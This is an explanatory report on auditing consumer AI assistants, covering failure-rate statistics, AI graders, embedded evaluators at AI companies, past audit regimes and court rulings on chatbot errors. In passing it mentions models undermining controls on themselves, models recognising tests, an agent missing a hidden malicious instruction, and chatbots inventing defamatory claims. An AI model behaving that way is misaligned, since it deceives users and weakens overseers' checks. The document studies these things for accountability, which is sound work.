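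The correction depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.96, the same observed 5 percent would imply a true rate of 1.2 percent, and at 0.95 it would imply no bad answers. To know the specificity to within half a percentage point, the auditor would need about 4,500 answers that doctors had judged to be good. Having doctors reread everything the grader flags is often simpler.

### Estimating the failure rate

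Suppose the doctors find 1,000 emergencies among the 4,000 high-risk conversations, and the assistant advised less urgent care in 40 of them. Among the 4,000 low-risk conversations they find four emergencies, one of which the assistant missed. Each high-risk conversation in the sample represents 5 a day, and each low-risk one represents 245. The assistant therefore misses an estimated 200 emergencies a day in the high-risk group and 245 in the low-risk group. Together that is 445 of an estimated 5,980 emergencies a day, or 7.4 percent.

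The assistant has clearly exceeded its limit of 1 percent, but the total number of missed emergencies is very uncertain, because more than half of the estimate depends on a single conversation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the low-risk group is about 6 to 1,400 missed emergencies a day.

An AI grader can narrow that range. If one low-risk conversation in 4,000 contains a missed emergency, 100,000 such conversations contain 25 missed emergencies. A grader with the same sensitivity and specificity as before would flag about 22 of these and about 3,000 harmless conversations, so doctors would read about 3,000 conversations instead of 100,000. The range would shrink to roughly 150 to 360 a day.

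### Tracing the causes

To fix the product, the company needs to know what causes the failures as well as how often they happen. The auditor looks for causes by replaying each failed conversation with one part of the product changed at a time, for example by removing the instruction to keep answers short, leaving out the search results, or switching off a filter. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each version needs perhaps 20 replays. If the original set-up fails 12 times out of 20 and the version without the short-answer instruction fails once, the instruction is very probably a cause. The auditor can do this only if the company kept the instructions and search results from the day of the conversation.

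The model's internals may help explain a failure, but they can't show that the product works. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal state and how well the model's output reflected it. The model could contain information about the man's clot while the answer on his screen was to wait until Monday.

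### Publishing the result and testing again

If a fault could kill someone, the auditor should tell the company at once and publish later. The published finding should state the dates, product version, languages and types of user it covers, and list the failures at each severity with their margins of error. It should also report the AI grader's rates of missed faults and false flags together because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander note, a grader could catch every fault by flagging everything. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence, but want a named human to sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

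Readers also need to know what the company kept back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, states at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets the public distinguish harmless redactions from ones that change the result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks if the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour changes. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. It also recommends combining occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, with automatic monitoring of the product and extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents.

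Each new model would need a new test. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of missed emergencies from 1 to 2 percent, the auditor would need about 2,300 emergencies for each version. If two doctors each spent three minutes reading every conversation, they would spend roughly 230 hours between them on each version. Putting the same questions to both versions would reduce the number needed, but some questions should be new each time, in case the company has corrected the answers to the old ones individually.

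Companies can do some of this before release. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations, with privacy protections, through an unreleased model. According to OpenAI, this improved its risk estimates and made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. An outside auditor could use the same method if the company supplied the conversations.

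The company or regulator must also decide in advance what happens if a new version fails, by setting thresholds for restricting or withdrawing the product and naming a person to act on them. Konrad and colleagues make this one of six conditions for deploying an AI system, which they call "Verification Coverage". The other conditions concern the share of use within the approved purpose, the strength of the checks, monitoring, a responsible party, and a way for affected people to appeal. Failing any one blocks approval. Monitoring is often missing even from regulated products. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 percent of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contained a forward-looking study of the device after its release.

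### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit's result.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions; filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
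| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Gray-box access; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; several audit teams; short-notice inspections | Methods of deception that nobody foresaw |

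In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible then. Its very uncertain estimates were that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

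The levels suit audits of whole companies better than an audit of the emergency claim. The health auditor needs users' conversations to estimate a failure rate, and access at AAL-1 and AAL-2 typically doesn't include them. The higher levels come with compute records and training data, which the auditor hardly needs.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits on independence rather than depth. They grade control over the auditor, the strength of the evidence, and whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the product. On the last criterion, an AI grader gets 0 if it uses the same model, prompts and hosting as the product, 2 if it comes from a different vendor with different tools, and 3 only if it shares no trained component at all. A doctor who checks the answers also gets 3. If a company won't reveal which model it uses, the grade can't exceed 1.

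Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the chance that an outside firm would catch and report a fault in an imaginary purchasing agent, which had missed a malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note. The chance is 9 percent if the firm uses the same family of model as the agent, and 77 percent if it uses a different vendor's model and fixed rules. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the values behind these figures, so the results show how their mathematical model behaves and don't measure how often real audits succeed.

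The health audit is weakest on evidence. If a regulator appointed the auditor and doctors graded the answers, it would score 3 on two scales. But an audit's overall score is its lowest, so if the failure rate depends on ordinary company logs, the whole audit gets only 1. Logs that the company signs and an outsider witnesses would raise this to 2. Using the lowest score is cautious, but it treats a 2 for evidence as equivalent to a 2 for control. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that this equivalence depends on how they drew up the scales. They provisionally suggest a minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems.

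### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, outside evaluators began to get much deeper access to AI companies than an account or an API gives. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

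The arrangements are still experimental. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in a favorable result.

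The four assessors in OpenAI's November programme are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Starting in early December, Transluce has six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can also read the models' written reasoning, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce, and it must approve the staff who take part. If Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

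Apart from OpenAI's redactions, the main limit on Transluce's report is that it can't include results about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but agrees with Transluce that the access is less than an employee has.

These terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which was also narrow. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved.

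None of this work is an audit of everyday consumer answers. OpenAI says its programme covers alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR's report on the four companies covered AI agents that the developers use internally. Accenture's work for Anthropic may come closest to a consumer audit, because it includes attacking models to find faults and testing their safeguards, but faults found this way wouldn't show how often real users in an emergency get the wrong advice.

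These are reasonable priorities after the break-ins of 2026, and they match the evaluators' expertise. But a consumer audit needs largely similar access, so a company that lets outsiders read training transcripts on its premises could probably arrange for doctors to read a sample of health conversations there too.

### A doctor behind every prescription

In a Utah pilot, a doctor at first checks every output. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the year-long pilot by Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The AI uses pictures of the patient's face and structured medical information. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

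The checks loosen in stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. In the last stage, doctors review only a weekly sample.

The early stages can catch common mistakes but can't rule out rare ones. If the doctor found nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of bad ones could still be 3 percent, and after 500 clean prescriptions it could be 0.6 percent. If the AI made a certain mistake in 1 percent of prescriptions, a weekly sample of 50 would include an example only about 40 percent of the time, though four weeks of samples would include one about 87 percent of the time.

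The pilot is also not independent verification. Nolla's chief medical advisor is one of the physicians overseeing it, and the company supplied the figure that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations. Outside dermatologists and state officials reviewed the design before approval. But the state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), says it is not an endorsement. The contract relaxes certain state rules for the company, and people who suffer physical harm keep most of their legal remedies. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

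Daily review after the fact works for acne because a day with the wrong cream rarely does lasting harm. An emergency can't wait a day, and a person with a clot shouldn't have to wait for a doctor to approve telling them to go to hospital. A health assistant could start with a few thousand users who had agreed to give a phone number. Doctors on shift would read every conversation about worrying symptoms within minutes and call anyone the assistant had wrongly told to wait. The company would also need a rule for returning to this closer checking after a serious error or a change of model.

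## What happened where independent audits were tried

Outside audits have a long history in other industries and a few years' history in AI, with mixed results. In India, factories polluted less after researchers changed how the factories' auditors were assigned and paid. A French company held a safety certificate for years while it filled breast implants with unapproved silicone.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

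The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where heavily polluting plants already had to have their emissions measured every year by an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

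Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. The regulator could already close a plant or cut off its electricity, but it needed accurate readings to know which plants to penalize.

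The new rules were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements would be the easiest to copy in an audit of a health assistant. Suppose an auditor grades 8,000 conversations and passes 50 dangerous answers to please the company. A second team that rereads a random 5 percent of the conversations has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one of those answers. The rereading takes 20 hours at three minutes per conversation. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a permanent "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States.

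Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, made the breast implants and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. European law required the manufacturer to get a certificate from an approved inspection company, which the manufacturer chose and paid. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm. In a 2017 judgment on a German patient's claim, the EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the business records or had an implant tested. PIP hid the unapproved silicone from the inspectors, and the fraud came to light only when the French regulator inspected the factory in 2010. A British expert review later found that PIP's implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other implants.

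An inspector on a government salary could also have missed the silicone if he announced his visits and tested nothing, so the fee may not be to blame. TÜV Rheinland was mainly checking PIP's design file and quality system, and patients had no reason to know how little the certificate showed about the implant they received. The court held that the rules at the time did not generally require inspection companies to make surprise visits or test implants unless they had evidence of a problem. An EU regulation adopted in 2017 requires surprise visits at least once every five years.

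Unannounced checks are much easier with a chatbot, because an auditor can open an ordinary account on any day. A review that covers only the company's internal evaluations has the same weakness as the PIP certificate.

### Publishing the results

No law required the best-known audit of a commercial AI product, and the companies it examined didn't commission it. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. They used pictures of members of parliament with a fairly even mix of sexes and skin tones. The software did worst on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies an anonymised version of their paper in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

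For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | In the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 3.6 points |
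| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | 31.4 points |

The three named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, for whom their error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. The re-test can't show whether they improved more than Amazon and Kairos, because nobody had tested those two in 2017. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates roughly like the ones the named companies had started with. The timing of the updates is better evidence that the audit mattered. IBM released a new version 66 days after it received the results, and the other two named companies did so within 190 days. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates.

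After its update, IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. Both figures could be correct, because IBM had counted only cases where its software was more than 99 percent confident, but a customer who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the product's error rate was far too low.

The audit covered a single task. The US standards agency NIST later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The companies named in the audit may also have tuned their software to the kind of photograph it used. The researchers hadn't shared the pictures, but they had explained in their paper how to rebuild the set.

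New York City also relies on publicity, but the companies that use the software do the publishing. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the employer or the result.

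For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits in the autumn of 2023. They found audits from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. This means that two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves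 whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said that it didn't.

Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may have been rational, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, although people in the audit business said many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Selective publication would explain the difference, but Wright and colleagues can't prove it.

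*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53 percent of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some unflattering results did reach the public. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, since one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios.

The published ratios were often unreliable. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditors left out applicants who had not stated their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. If *s* of *a* known women were selected and *x* applicants are unknown, the women's true selection rate could be as low as *s*/(*a* + *x*) or as high as (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). With 50 unknown applicants in the earlier example, the ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Across the audits that gave the necessary figures, 70 percent of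 the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they resembled the known applicants, the share would fall to 28 percent.

Other audits had little connection to real hiring. About one in six reports used test data instead of real applicants' records, and at least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer could post an audit that included no data on its own applicants. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

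### What follows a bad result

Nobody can say whether Local Law 144 has made hiring fairer, because the public doesn't know which employers use the tools or what the unpublished audits found. The evidence is clearer that employers risked little by ignoring the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's consumer agency had checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

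Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller to the hotline was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but the agency itself agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a way to find violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

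Enforcement may become stricter now that the agency has a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, a bigger budget and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and customer-service chatbots before the agency contacts them.

An audit seems to need at least one reader who can impose consequences on the company for a bad result. In Gujarat, the audit reports went to a regulator that could close the plant, so the audits could work without public attention. The face-recognition companies had no regulator, but they faced pressure from newspapers, customers and competitors. New York's employers faced little pressure from the regulator or the public, because the agency rarely acted and job applicants could seldom find the audits.

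Audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act go to the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent audit every year. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as PIP did, but the auditor can't have sold it other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain in writing why it won't. The company must publish the report but can remove confidential information.

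The Commission also decides which services the strictest rules cover, so a company can't exempt itself as New York's employers could. But it is hard to tell whether the audits make platforms safer. Every service above the threshold must be audited, so there is no similar unaudited group to compare them with, and the Commission's own investigations could also explain any improvement. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, after an investigation it had opened almost a year before the first audit reports came out.

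These rules now extend to ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a "Very Large Online Search Engine" in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it is the first chatbot in this category. The designation dates from 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

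The audits may not cover all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users. If ChatGPT answers the man with the swollen calf without searching the web, the audit might not cover that answer. The auditor also checks whether OpenAI has met its duties under the Act and doesn't have to measure how often answers are wrong. One of those duties is to assess and reduce risks to public health, so an auditor could reasonably ask how OpenAI knows that its medical answers are safe. Depending on how strict the auditor is, they might want to see a failure rate or might accept a description of OpenAI's procedures.

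### Auditing a product that keeps changing

The lessons about incentives should apply fairly well to chatbots. A regulator could collect a fee from each deployer, assign the auditors and have a second team repeat part of their work. The repeat check would be easier than in Gujarat, where a second engineer could not measure the same smoke as the first. A second doctor can read the exact conversation that the first one graded, even after the company has replaced the model.

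Random assignment would be harder, because it needs many auditors to choose from. Gerchick and colleagues counted only 11 auditors under Local Law 144, and three firms produced 56 percent of the reports. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, but doctors who can grade health answers are much easier to find.

Yearly audits are poorly suited to chatbots that change often. One that changes every three weeks goes through about 17 versions between audits. Even in hiring, where tools probably change more slowly, some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones. Suppose an update makes a health assistant miss blood clots, and the company notices and fixes the fault after six weeks. A single test on a random day of the year has a 12 percent chance of falling within those six weeks. With twelve tests on random days, the chance that at least one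 does is 77 percent. On the same budget, each of the twelve would have to be smaller, so they would catch common faults well but rare ones poorly.

The re-test of the face software is also a poor model for auditing chatbots in one respect. That software had one task with two possible answers, so the researchers could test every version on the same pictures and compare error rates. A chatbot answers questions on every subject, and an auditor has to keep replacing the test questions, which makes results from different years harder to compare.

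Fixing a chatbot can be quicker and less disruptive than the remedies in the older cases. Closing a plant puts people out of work, and removing an implant takes surgery. A chatbot company can often go back to last month's version within hours, or block one subject while it fixes a fault. A regulator could therefore demand a correction on evidence too weak to justify closing a factory, if the audit reports the fault while the faulty version is still in use. Audits under the Digital Services Act are slow by this standard. The first platforms under its strictest rules published their audits about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, the first audit of ChatGPT would appear in spring 2028 and cover answers given as early as January 2027.

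## Whom courts have held responsible for wrong answers

Few courts have yet held a company responsible for a wrong answer from a chatbot or an AI search summary. Most of the large cases are at an early stage, when a judge decides only whether a claim may go ahead and the plaintiffs' accounts are still allegations.

### An airline's refund rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the discount six days after the death. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, did not allow claims after travel.

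In February 2024, Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation against Air Canada before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The claim has five parts: the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was wrong or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and the customer lost money as a result.

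Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, employees or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The well-known phrase "separate legal entity" comes from the tribunal's own summary of this argument. The tribunal answered that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another, or check one against the other. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms but never supplied a copy, so a company that supplied its terms might do better on that point.

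Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it may not concern the kind of AI that companies use now. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the customer's conversation with it took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The reasoning still fits any deployer whose chatbot answers questions about the deployer's own services. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot misstated the chain's refund policy, the chain would be in much the same position as Air Canada, whoever had built the model. It is less certain that the reasoning covers medical advice, because the tribunal based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between Air Canada and its customer, and the man with the swollen calf may have paid nothing for his answer.

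The tribunal also found that Air Canada had been careless, though it heard no evidence about how the airline had tested the chatbot. With good test records, Air Canada could have argued that it had taken reasonable care even though the answer was wrong. OpenAI won a case in Georgia partly with a similar argument.

### A false accusation that nobody believed

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The journalist, Frederick Riehl, was researching a real lawsuit by a gun-rights foundation on whose board he sat. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't go online, but after repeated requests it summarised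 an embezzlement case that didn't exist. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. One was that under Georgia law a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as fact. The court asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have thought. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and he had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. ChatGPT had also warned him that it couldn't open the link, and *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) notes that it had warned him the lawsuit was too recent for its training data.

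The court also found no proof of fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he didn't challenge OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. He argued that releasing a product known to make things up was careless. The court rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.

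Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. He also hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires of anyone seeking punitive damages.

Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks we can draw only limited lessons from such a weak case. He points out that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, all suits of this kind will fail. He also notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. Independent tests could provide a different standard. If an outsider had shown that a rival's chatbot invented accusations half as often, Walters could have argued that OpenAI should have matched it. He would still have lost, because nobody had believed the accusation and it had not harmed him.

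### Google's summary of two publishers

In January 2026, when users typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". If they accepted, an AI Overview said the company was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and bills for phone calls that never took place, and associated the publisher and its subsidiary with firms they had nothing to do with. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention either publisher.

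The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process the email and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar summary appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The publishers went to the Munich Regional Court I, which on 28 May ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims (LG München I, 2026). Each breach could cost Google up to €250,000.

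Google relied on a 2018 decision by Germany's highest civil court, which held that a search engine has to act on other people's content only after somebody reports an obvious violation, because it can't check the whole web in advance. The Munich court held that an AI Overview is Google's own content, because the summary had its own wording and structure and only Google controlled the algorithms. Above all, some of the worst claims appeared on none of the linked pages, so the publishers couldn't sue the owners of those pages over them. The court wanted to avoid leaving the publishers with nobody to hold responsible, which might have happened if Google had been able to wait for reports of obvious violations.

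Google's lawyers also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court was willing to assume this, but held that people remain liable for a false statement even when readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, since many people read only the headline. The court added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Pew found that people rarely click the links, which suggests that the court was right about how they use the feature.

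The court said Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone, but Google hadn't done so even after the publishers complained. Oumi made roughly this comparison when it tested thousands of Google's summaries for grounding. The court left open whether Google must check summaries before anyone complains.

The publishers didn't win on every point. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that they failed to prove that a claim about a debt collection agency was false. The burden of proof was theirs because the claim wasn't damaging enough to shift it to Google. Another disputed statement appeared in neither summary.

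The judgment is a preliminary injunction, a quick order that protects the publishers while the dispute continues. It awards no damages and isn't final. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google said on 12 June it would appeal. Under German procedure the appeal can go no further than the Higher Regional Court in Munich, so the highest civil court could settle the question only in a full lawsuit. A Google spokesperson quoted in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) said the company invests heavily so that the "vast majority" of summaries are accurate, which may well be true but doesn't help the two publishers.

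### Why OpenAI won and Google lost

Each company had published a false accusation of dishonesty and then argued that users knew not to rely on AI. The facts and legal tests were otherwise almost entirely different.

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Munich publishers v. Google |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff wanted | Money | An order to stop |
| Fault required | Carelessness; for a public figure, actual malice | None |
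| Reader the court had in mind | A journalist who knew that ChatGPT invents things | An ordinary search user |
| Warnings | Several, in the chat and in OpenAI's terms | None in the summary, the court found |
| Complaint before the suit | None | By letter, email and online form |
| Harm | None, as Walters admitted | Damage to the publishers' reputation |

The most important difference is probably whether the plaintiff had to prove fault. German law lets a person get a court order to stop a false statement without proving that anyone was careless, because the order mainly concerns future conduct. Walters wanted damages for a past statement, which Georgia law awards only to people who can prove fault. OpenAI's industry-leading efforts would therefore have mattered little in Munich.

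The warnings mattered in Georgia because the court asked whether a particular reader would have believed the answer. It didn't decide what would happen if ChatGPT gave the same answer to somebody who had never noticed a disclaimer and believed it all. The Munich court took account of the missing warning, but a line saying AI can make mistakes would probably not have protected Google from liability, since the court also held that a chance to find the truth elsewhere is no excuse. That seems sensible, because standing notices had little effect in some of the experiments on users.

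Other German courts have been less strict. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin decision of 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich one, which rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. The Berlin court thought users understood that such summaries were drawn from other websites and that the search company supplied only the technical framework. The legal question differed from the one in Munich, because the plaintiff wanted the summary treated as the search company's own advertising, but the two courts also disagree about how people read a summary. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

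### Suits against Google in the United States

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost customers. It alleges that an AI Overview included the claim that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that none of the cited pages contained that claim. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 because of what Google had published. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. It doesn't appear to be a public figure, so it may not have to prove actual malice.

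Google said that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. However, PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that a search in November 2025 still produced the claim about the attorney general. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the 30-day limit for moving it, having tried almost three months after learning how much was at stake. The judge didn't consider whether the summary was defamatory.

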